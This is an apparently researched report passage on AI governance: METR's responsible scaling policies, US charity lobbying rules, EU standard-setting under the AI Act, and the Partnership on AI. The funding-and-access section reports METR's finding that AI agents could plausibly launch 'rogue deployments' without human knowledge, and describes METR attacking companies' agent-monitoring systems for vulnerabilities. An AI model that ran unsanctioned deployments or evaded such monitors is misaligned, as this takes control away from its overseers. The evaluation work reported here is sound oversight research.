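| Testing that draws out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

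The elements every company includes are the least likely to delay a product. A third of the companies name no conditions under which they would stop developing a model, though such conditions were the central point of the 2023 proposal.

Legislators have since adopted parts of the norm. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk. METR can't claim all the credit, because a California state senator and the UK's technology secretary were already talking about responsible scaling, as its 2023 post noted. But METR is a good example of how a small charity with no formal power can shape the law by drafting something companies are willing to adopt.

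### What the policies commit companies to

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the twelve documents for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

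Low scores are unsurprising when the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. The scoring also involves judgment, and it measures what a company has written down, which may be more or less than what it does. The companies' own best practices are a more telling benchmark. A developer that adopted the strongest practice of any of the twelve on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where such a developer would score 75% and the median is 20%. Developers also have the least excuse in governance, since they can copy banks' internal audit departments without any new science. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

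The frameworks are often loosely worded. Most companies write that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, and it isn't clear who would make the final decision. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept. Several measure their risk relative to competitors, so they could all loosen their standards together. Some commitments have weakened between versions, and because companies don't always publish a log of changes with reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. Without enforcement, companies quickly took up the practice of publishing a framework but left out most of the strict content.

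Anthropic's February 2026 revision is the clearest case of a retreat. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The new version separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what others do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It also adds a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as public but nonbinding.

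Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the slower studies were too ambiguous to prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped. Third, a single company probably could not put in place some of the safeguards needed for the most capable models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported a blunter explanation from an executive, who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

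METR had anticipated this problem in 2023. It suggested that a policy could let a developer keep scaling if rivals' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and the developer had exhausted other remedies, including intensive advocacy for regulation. But the developer would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic made no such statement and described the change as a move to more realistic commitments.

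Chris Painter, then METR's policy director, had reviewed an early draft, so *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* goes too far in claiming that Anthropic consulted no safety researchers. He told TIME that Anthropic "believes it needs to shift into triage mode with its safety plans", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). METR could comment on the draft but had no power to block it.

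The revised policy gave outsiders a larger role in checking. Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in certain circumstances, must appoint outside experts to review it. METR has reviewed parts of the February and August 2026 reports. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, though, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes how it selects them.

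### How much a charity may lobby

A charity may freely propose norms to companies, but tax law restricts how it deals with politicians, most strictly in elections. An organization exempt under section 501(c)(3) may not support or oppose any candidate for public office, whether with money, volunteers or published statements. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022), a report by congressional staff, describes the ban as absolute, although the IRS sometimes overlooks a small, unintentional violation that the charity corrects. A charity that loses its exemption this way can never qualify as a 501(c)(4) social welfare organization. METR could therefore publish a comparison of AI bills, but it couldn't endorse a candidate who wrote one of them.

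Congress never defined how much lobbying is "substantial", and courts have looked at all the circumstances, including volunteers' time. One court held that lobbying at roughly 16 to 20% of spending was substantial, while another held that less than 5% of an organization's activities was not. A charity between those figures can't be sure whether its lobbying is substantial, and if it is, the charity could lose its exemption.

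Most public charities can avoid the guesswork by filing the short Form 5768, which opts them into the spending test in section 501(h). Churches and private foundations can't use it. The test bases a charity's lobbying limit on how much it spends on its exempt purposes. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the rates: 20% of the first $500,000, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest.

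A charity that spends $10 million a year can therefore spend up to $650,000 of it on lobbying. The first $1.5 million allows $100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 = $225,000, and the other $8.5 million allows 5%, or $425,000. The charity could spend the whole $650,000 on meetings with legislators, but no more than a quarter of it, $162,500, on grass roots lobbying, which means urging the public to act on a bill, for example through advertisements asking voters to call their legislators.

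The limit stops rising at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million. Congress set that ceiling in 1976 and has not adjusted it for inflation. A charity that spent $71 million in one year could use only 1.4% of that money for lobbying, so the largest charities may prefer the vaguer test despite its risks.

A charity that has opted in pays a 25% tax on any lobbying spending over its limit. If the $10 million charity spent $900,000 on lobbying, none of it grass roots, it would be $250,000 over and owe $62,500. It would lose its exemption only if its lobbying over four years normally exceeded 150% of the total allowed. With a limit of $650,000 a year, that means more than $3.9 million in four years, or an average of more than $975,000 a year. It could therefore overspend by $250,000 every year, pay the tax, and remain a charity. For a charity that has not opted in, the IRS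 has no penalty smaller than revocation.

### What does not count as lobbying

Comments to executive agencies count as lobbying only if they ask officials to support or oppose legislation, so METR could freely send its views on the Commerce Department's proposed AI reporting rule, draft guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, and the White House's AI Action Plan.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) also lists four kinds of communication that a charity using the spending test need not count, even if they concern a bill:

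- Nonpartisan analysis, study or research. The charity may reach a conclusion about the bill if it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own view, and doesn't directly urge them to contact legislators.
- Discussion of broad social or economic problems, such as the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks, without a position on particular legislation.
- Technical advice that a legislative committee or similar body has requested in writing. A request from a single legislator isn't enough.
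- Self-defense, meaning communication with legislators about a measure that could affect the charity's own existence, powers, tax exemption or right to receive deductible gifts.

Under the regulations in the eCFR, a report that only identifies the legislators who are undecided on a bill may still qualify as nonpartisan analysis, because it encourages readers to act but does not do so "directly". Printing the legislators' phone numbers with a request to call them would disqualify it. Alliance for Justice's *The Nonpartisan Analysis, Study, or Research Exception to IRS Lobbying Rules*, a guide for nonprofits, recommends using the exception carefully to do more advocacy with less lobbying expense.

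Painter, now METR's president, gave written testimony to the Senate in September 2026 about an incident involving OpenAI's AI agents and Hugging Face. If the committee invited him in writing, METR could leave the cost out of its lobbying total even if he discussed a pending bill. The Forum's policy against lobbying is therefore stricter than the law that applies to METR.

### Public support and private benefit

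A Section 501(c)(3) organization is a private foundation unless it qualifies as a public charity, and most research charities qualify by showing broad support. Over a five-year period, at least a third of their support must normally come from the public or government. Gifts from any one individual, company or private foundation count as public support only up to 2% of total support, while grants from government agencies and other publicly supported charities generally count in full.

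Suppose a charity receives $50 million over five years, so each ordinary donor's gifts count as public support only up to $1 million. If one foundation gives $30 million and 20 people give $1 million each, public support is $1 million + $20 million = $21 million, or 42%, and the charity passes. If the foundation gives $40 million and only ten people give $1 million each, public support is $11 million, or 22%. Because that is at least 10%, the charity could still qualify if other evidence, such as a representative board and continuous public fundraising, showed that it was publicly supported.

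A charity that fails both versions of the support test becomes a private foundation, which pays a 20% tax on almost anything it spends on lobbying. The test matters in AI safety because a few wealthy donors provide much of the money. Organizations that exist exclusively for "testing for public safety" can avoid private foundation status without passing a support test. An AI evaluator might qualify, but donors can't deduct gifts to such an organization, so this option suits a body funded by fees.

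No part of a charity's earnings may go to insiders such as its founders or directors, and it may also benefit other private parties only incidentally. In 1965 the IRS granted exemption to a group that tested boating equipment and set safety standards for it, but in 1968 it refused exemption to one that mainly tested drugs for pharmaceutical companies, because such testing was an ordinary part of the companies' business. An AI evaluator that ran paid pre-release tests and gave the results only to the developer would look uncomfortably like the second group. Publishing its methods and findings would make it look more like the first. Companies may still take part in a charity, as they do in the Partnership on AI, if the work serves the public.

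### Pairing a charity with an action fund

Groups that want to lobby beyond these limits often set up a second organization under section 501(c)(4), which covers social welfare organizations. The second organization may lobby without limit for its purposes, but its donors get no charitable deduction. It may also campaign for candidates as long as that isn't its primary activity, and the Joint Committee on Taxation notes that some such organizations might spend up to half their budget on campaigning.

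The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy charity in San Francisco, has a companion of this kind, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The fund co-sponsored California's SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The fund and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) were among 20 organizations that wrote to Senate leaders in September 2026 to ask for a law under which the government, instead of AI companies, would set binding safety standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and no federal override of strong state laws.

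The letter named no bill, but it probably counts as lobbying because it asked senators for particular provisions. Charities such as the Future of Life Institute also signed, and signing a letter uses little of a charity's lobbying allowance. METR did not sign.

A charity and its action fund must be legally separate, with their own accounts and records. They may share an office and staff if the fund pays its share of the costs. If the charity gives the fund money, it must restrict the grant to charitable work or count it as lobbying. In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the limits on charities' lobbying partly because a charity that wanted to lobby more could do so through an affiliate whose donors cannot deduct their gifts.

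Pairing a charity with an action fund can make a body that sets norms harder to trust. An action fund generally need not disclose its donors to the public, so outsiders can't easily find out whether an AI company or a rival is paying for its campaign. Lawmakers may also treat the charity and the fund as one group, even if their accounts are separate, and discount the charity's research. METR's influence depends on companies and officials of different political views trusting its measurements, so it has more to lose from a lobbying arm than an advocacy group would.

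### Money and access

METR's first large grant came in 2024, when donors brought together by the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, committed about $38 million to Canary, METR's joint project with the research organization RAND. METR's share was about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, many times the Forum's annual revenue. Its other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

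METR accepts no payment from developers for evaluations, and it has tightened its rule on donations from their employees. An earlier version, which METR's founder Beth Barnes described in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, excluded donations from senior decision-makers at AI companies and kept donations from other staff below half of METR's funding. According to its *Why donate?*, METR now can't accept any donation made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. That wording doesn't mention investors or former employees, who may also have a large financial stake in a developer.

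Access is harder to make independent, because METR needs developers to let it test unreleased models. Developers also give METR free tokens, the units in which companies meter use of a model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually frank about the effects of this dependence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how the companies monitored the models. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them hard to shut down.

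The four companies could not veto the report, an improvement on earlier arrangements that required METR to submit some reports for approval. But any of them could have left the exercise without readers knowing, as long as it did so before approving the use of its private information. The companies could also redact private information, and METR flagged a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although a reader who wants to know which developer is the most careless would find those comparisons the most useful part.

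METR has used this access to find new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems for monitoring AI agents. Its staff spent three weeks attacking each company's systems, working with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research on OpenAI's. A company that disliked the results could decline the next exercise, and METR's main sanction would be to say so publicly. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had not intended to claim that it audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight. Proposals for mandatory auditing of frontier AI would replace this reliance on goodwill with a legal right of access.

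Access also obliges METR to keep secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within METR, which cover information about the models, its relationships with AI companies, and its funding. Attackers stole one of its access keys in 2026, but the key was only for public models, and METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

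### Subpoenas and threats to tax exemption

Charities that criticize AI companies can face expensive legal demands. In 2025, while defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had opposed or questioned its plan to restructure as a for-profit company. They included Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53, and the Midas Project, a small watchdog group. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy had served him at home with a demand for his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had intervened in the case on Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group. Encode denied that Musk was funding it.

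OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask whether its opponent in court was paying its critics, but messages about a state bill are much harder to connect to that question. Anyone who receives such a subpoena can object, and a court must narrow or cancel it if it imposes an undue burden. Since *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court has also protected advocacy groups from having to reveal their members. But a group with a handful of staff has to hire lawyers to argue this, and the cost may discourage it even if it wins. METR has a further reason to worry. One developer in a lawsuit could try to obtain what METR knows about another, and a confidentiality agreement doesn't override a court order.

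The federal government can threaten a charity's tax exemption. In 2025 President Donald Trump said that the government would take away Harvard's, and that September he signed a memorandum directing the IRS to make sure that no tax-exempt organization was financing political violence. In 2024 the House passed a bill that would have let the Treasury revoke the exemption of groups it considered supporters of terrorism, but the Senate did not take it up. These measures were not aimed at AI evaluators, but a charity whose findings embarrass an administration or a company it favors could reasonably fear an audit.

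Federal law offers some protection. It bars the president and senior White House staff from asking the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. The IRS normally has to examine a charity before revoking its exemption, and the charity can appeal within the agency and then go to court. But this can take years, and donors may leave long before it ends. Many foundations give only or mainly to 501(c)(3) organizations, so METR could lose much of its funding if it lost its exemption. A trade association would be in less danger, since its members deduct their dues as a business expense whether or not the association is tax-exempt.

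## CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, a standards committee

Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), the European committee that writes standards for the EU AI Act, has more leverage than METR, which can only persuade companies to adopt its ideas. EU authorities must presume that a company following an accepted standard complies with the matching part of the law. CEN and CENELEC, two nonprofit associations under Belgian law, set up JTC 21 in June 2021. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. The committee's main task is to write standards for the Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run a power grid.

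### From a request to the Official Journal

Since 1985, EU lawmakers have often limited product laws to essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards bodies. The AI Act, for instance, requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate but contains no method for measuring it.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, starts the process with a formal request. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten aspects of AI, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, and in 2025 it issued a new request to fit the final text of the Act. It left out ETSI, the third recognized European standards body. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that the Commission did so because it thought American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand there.

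Five working groups draft the texts. Experts join through a national standards body but speak for themselves in the groups, not for their country. Davenport, who convenes the working group on data and bias, asked for more contributors to it in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. Seven European Commission officials also follow the work, according to the Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. They explain the law and review drafts, but they can't vote and don't write the text.

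When a draft is ready, the national bodies open a public enquiry, in which anyone may comment, and then hold a formal vote. A standard passes if at least 55% of the members voting yes or no are in favor and the countries in favor hold at least 65% of the population of all the countries that voted. If only the 27 EU countries voted, Germany and France could not block a standard by themselves, because the other 25 hold about 66% of the population. If Austria joined them, the share in favor would drop to about 64% and the standard would fail.

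Finally, the Commission checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The Commission has often used outside consultants for this check, but for AI it is using its own staff. They use a checklist to assess whether the requirements are clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and whether others could reproduce the tests. Member states and the European Parliament can object even after publication, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

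EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to complete this process. The formal vote closed on June 11, 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and CEN and CENELEC announced publication in July. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates the standard's legal effect to October 14, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal.

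### What the presumption of conformity is worth

In EU law, a harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request. Using one is voluntary, but if a company follows one cited in the Official Journal, the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. They can still prove otherwise.

A standard can also determine who checks a system. Most high-risk systems need only the provider's own assessment. But a company that sells remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, may assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise, it must pay an outside body to do the assessment. Makers of some products that contain AI, such as toys, face a similar choice. For these companies, applying the standard could avoid the cost and delay of an outside review.

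JTC 21 cannot act against a company that ignores its work. National authorities and, for some systems, the Commission's AI Office enforce the AI Act. A provider that breaches the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

EN 18286 applies to Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. A company can meet requirements of this kind and still sell a system that discriminates. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the usual focus on process makes it harder to enforce an outcome. Similarly, as *Regulating AI Agents* points out, the draft standard on accuracy offers metrics and methods but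 sets no minimum accuracy a system must reach before it can be sold.

No harmonised standard covers general-purpose models. The Commission's request concerns only high-risk systems, and although the Act also allows standards for general-purpose models, the EU has so far relied on a code of practice for them. A developer that builds a hiring tool on its own frontier model must meet the high-risk rules for the tool, but JTC 21 is not writing a standard on whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape its developer's control.

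### ISO/IEC 42001 and the lost year

When JTC 21 turned to quality management, ISO/IEC 42001 offered a possible shortcut. ISO and IEC, the global counterparts of CEN and CENELEC, published the standard in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews through which an organization runs its AI work. An organization can hire an independent certification body to audit its compliance. The certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025.

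An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organization manages AI, within the scope the organization chose for the audit. It doesn't show that any particular model is safe, and the standard doesn't specify any dangerous capability at which a developer must stop. A company with a hazardous model could get a certificate if it had identified the hazard, assessed it against its own criteria and documented what it did.

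An expert interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory said that large American technology companies pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 to serve as the AI Act's quality management standard. The Commission ruled it unsuitable. In ISO/IEC 42001, "risk" means risk to the organization, whereas the Act covers risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. An organization using the ISO definition could weigh harm to people against its own commercial opportunities. A comparison by BSI (2026), the British standards body, shows that neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, includes the regulatory compliance strategy that Article 17 requires.

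JTC 21 eventually went through ISO/IEC 42001 line by line, kept what fitted the Act and wrote the rest itself. The dispute delayed the start of this work by more than a year. Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that big companies were stalling on purpose, but a real disagreement over what "risk" means would be enough to explain the delay. Either way, the episode is good evidence that the Commission can stop industry from turning its preferred text into law.

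### Missed deadlines and the Digital Omnibus

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 30, 2025, so that companies would have more than a year to apply them before the high-risk rules took effect in August 2026. The work fell far behind. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

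In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The package also cut the number of stages before publication. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members had warned that this could undermine consensus. The new target was still later than the date the rules were due to apply.

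EU lawmakers then postponed the high-risk rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act that entered into force on July 27, 2026. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety law. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the formal text of the Omnibus, list late standards among the reasons for the changes. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission must also request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and existing product laws together.

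The Commission had first proposed tying the start of the rules to the availability of standards or other support. Fixed dates are better for a committee with so many company members. Under the first proposal, a company that wanted to postpone regulation would have had a reason to slow the drafting. With fixed dates, delay only leaves the company without a presumption of conformity when the rules begin.

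In late 2026, companies could rely on EN 18286 more than a year before they needed it. But the standards for risk management, cybersecurity and logging matter at least as much, and CEN and CENELEC had promised those only for the end of the year.

### When a standard becomes law

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once its reference is published in the Official Journal, so the Court can interpret it. The Court relied partly on the Commission's duty to monitor the drafting and check the result. The case concerned a youth center in Dublin whose floors and ceilings cracked because it was built on crushed stone containing pyrite, a mineral that swells. The supplier's contract referred to a harmonised standard.

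If standards are law, people should be able to read them for free. Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety. The Commission refused because the standards were under copyright. On March 5, 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest required their disclosure. In the United States, a federal appeals court held in 2023 that Public.Resource.Org's noncommercial posting of standards that agencies had incorporated into regulations was fair use.

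The European ruling gives people a right to request standards from the Commission, but it doesn't stop standards bodies from selling them. DIN sells the German edition of EN 18286 from €149.80 (DIN, 2026). These sales help fund the national bodies, so free publication would threaten their income.

The ruling also covers only finished standards. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission was not ensuring openness in the drafting. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of meetings, and to make consultants disclose their clients. The Commission replied that drafts, minutes and agendas have no legal effect and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. It also said it didn't know who employed the experts, since the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed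 each one.

In April 2026, the European Ombudsman noted that the Court had not decided whether the public has a right to these working documents (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). She closed the case on November 25 without finding maladministration (case page for the reply by the European Commission, 2026). Anyone can now obtain the text of EN 18286, but there is still no official list of the companies whose employees wrote it.

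### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory had no official list of JTC 21's participants, so it searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who appeared to be involved. Of these, 54 (38%) worked for companies and 24 (17%) for consultancies, which do not have to say whom they represent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American corporations, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. The Chinese company Huawei also had four.

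This was a sample, since ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the committee at more than 300 experts from over 20 countries. People who promote their work on LinkedIn may also be more likely than others to work for companies. By contrast, the Commission says JTC 21's own questionnaire, from March 2025, showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the experts. But a questionnaire counts only those who answer, and an "independent" expert may be a consultant with corporate clients. Neither figure measures influence. One officer of a national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there keep track of the work and at most five write the standards.

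For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organizations that develop AI, including Mistral and the defense company Helsing, about the standards. *Regulating AI Agents*, citing their work, reports that academics and civil society groups often don't take part because they lack money or don't know that they can.

Participation takes substantial money and time. Participants may have to pay a membership fee to their national body, and they typically cover their own travel to meetings. One expert from a nonprofit needed nine months to get access to the documents. A representative of the European Trade Union Confederation said that collecting feedback and attending meetings was a full-time job.

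The EU pays four organizations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests in standard-setting. On average, the trade unions receive €366,000 a year and the consumer body, ANEC, €1.37 million. These sums have to cover standards for every industry, not just AI. The four organizations have no vote, but they have some influence. Small Business Standards convenes the working group that wrote EN 18286, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* credits ANEC's experts with contributing to it from the beginning.

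A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has an office. One expert recalled seeing people from seven countries raise their hands to support the same view, then realizing they all had the same line manager. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. These employees have to present the position their national committee has agreed, but they can help shape it first. On the French committee, more than half of the members came from industry and 4% from civil society.

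Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude AI providers and their expertise, which is a fair reason not to ban company experts but doesn't justify hiding who employs them.

JTC 21 has little reason to lobby, because the Commission comes to it for standards. Industry puts pressure on the committee instead. At least two of its experts also worked for DIGITALEUROPE, which lobbies for the technology industry in Brussels.

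### Private standards in the United States

In the United States, standards bodies usually choose their own projects. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private nonprofit, accredits them and approves their texts as American National Standards if they have followed its rules. These require balance among interests, as Circular A-119 does, and are more specific on three other points:

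- Openness. Anyone whom the standard directly and materially affects may take part. A body can't require them to become a member first, and its fees must not be an undue barrier.
- Consensus. A majority of the committee must vote, and at least two-thirds of those voting yes or no must approve. The committee must also respond to objections in writing.
- Appeal. An objector can challenge the process within the standards body and then before ANSI.

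Based on Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, JTC 21 would exceed ANSI's one-third guideline for safety standards even if only company employees were counted, not consultants. But an ANSI committee can treat companies that make a product and companies that buy it as separate interests, so a committee with the same members might still meet the guideline.

An American standard gets legal force only if a government adopts it. Circular A-119 directs federal agencies to prefer private standards and encourages them to send staff to standards committees. Those staff may vote, unlike the Commission's officials in JTC 21. American officials therefore have more say while a standard is being written, but EU officials have more control over what gets written and whether it has legal effect.

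### Packed votes and misused standards

Two Supreme Court cases show how companies can turn a standards body against their competitors. The first involved the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), whose boiler safety code many states had written into law. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that shut off a boiler when its water runs low. In 1971, a smaller rival, Hydrolevel, won over an important customer with a device that shut off the boiler after a short delay. A McDonnell & Miller vice president sat on the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter asking ASME about such delays, and the chairman then wrote the reply. The reply, on ASME letterhead, suggested that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff showed it to customers.

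In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Court held the society liable under antitrust law, although it had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. The volunteers had acted with the society's apparent authority, and the Court reasoned that liability would encourage such bodies to police their volunteers.

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned steel companies that packed a standards meeting to keep out a competing product. The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code that many states and cities adopt. In 1980 its members were due to vote on whether to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and attend the meeting, paid their expenses and told them to vote against the proposal. It lost by 394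 votes to 390.

The association found that the steel companies had circumvented its rules without breaking them. Allied Tube argued that it was covered by the protection for petitioning the government, because governments would adopt the code and it had only been trying to influence legislation. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the association was a private body whose members included companies with a financial interest in the result.

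JTC 21's final vote would be hard to pack in this way, since 230 more attendees would add no national votes. The national committees would be easier to pack, especially those in which only a few members do the work.

Congress responded to the liability risk with the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, the statute that AMTSO invoked. The act requires courts to judge standards bodies under the rule of reason, and it limits damages. If the body has notified the antitrust agencies of its activities, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual damages, so a rival that lost $10 million would collect $10 million instead of the usual $30 million.

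To qualify for the protection, a body must have the five attributes in Circular A-119, which is why the Justice Department wanted the court in the AMTSO case to look at the facts. The protection covers the organization but not participating companies, so it would have reduced the damages against ASME but would not have helped Allied Tube. The Frontier Model Forum probably wouldn't qualify for its briefs, because only its members decide what goes into them.

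Europe has no similar statute. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard is normally lawful if participation is unrestricted, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and access to the standard is fair.

### Can consensus keep up?

The Commission sent its first request in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, and the first standard took legal effect almost 41 months later. By then companies were selling AI agents that work on their own for hours. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that existing standards don't yet adequately account for them.

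Defenders of formal standards can reply that a standard can leave out anything that ages quickly. Rules on keeping records, assigning responsibility and investigating failures will apply to next year's models too. This is a good argument for EN 18286, but it doesn't apply to tests for dangerous capabilities, which developers have to revise as models improve.

For those, standards bodies have quicker documents:

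| Document | Who approves it | How long it lasts | Can it give a presumption of conformity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European standard | National bodies, after a public enquiry | Review at least every five years | Yes, if the Commission requested it and cites it |
| Technical specification | National bodies, with no enquiry required | Review within three years | No |
| Workshop agreement | The people and organizations in the workshop | Three years, renewable once | No |

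A technical specification can be a first step toward a full standard. In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary code on AI cybersecurity. ETSI turned it into a technical specification within about three months, and a full European standard followed. A workshop agreement usually takes about a year. It could suit a method for testing whether a model's safeguards resist jailbreaks, which developers and outside evaluators would write together.

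But these documents are quicker to produce because they skip some of the checks. A company would find it much easier to fill a workshop with allies than to win over national bodies representing 65% of the population. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 was slow, but a faster procedure might have let through a definition of risk that the Commission considered wrong for the law.

If JTC 21 fails to deliver standards, the Commission can itself write "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it said it had no plans to do so and might instead issue guidance to fill the gaps.

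## The Partnership on AI and the EU code of practice, two multistakeholder bodies

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models took a little over nine months to write, while JTC 21 needed more than three years to get its first standard into law. Companies, universities, campaign groups and governments took part in writing the code. Private bodies had already brought such groups together, and the best known in AI is the Partnership on AI, a US charity that technology companies set up in 2016. Developers are free to ignore either body's texts, but the EU code is based on legal duties, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026.

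### The Partnership's seats and money

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016, and Apple joined within months. In the partnership's *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2021), founding executive director Terah Lyons explained its premise that making sure AI is fair, safe and inclusive is too important a job for any one group.

The founders promised companies and outsiders equal representation on the board. In January 2017 they added six directors from outside the founding companies, including people from the American Civil Liberties Union, the MacArthur Foundation and the University of California, Berkeley, as well as Dario Amodei of OpenAI, then a nonprofit lab. Amodei now runs Anthropic, and both companies are among the developers that AI safety norms are meant to constrain, so a director's classification as nonprofit or corporate can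 quickly become outdated. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, chaired the board when the Partnership on AI's *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair* (2020) announced Lyons's departure.

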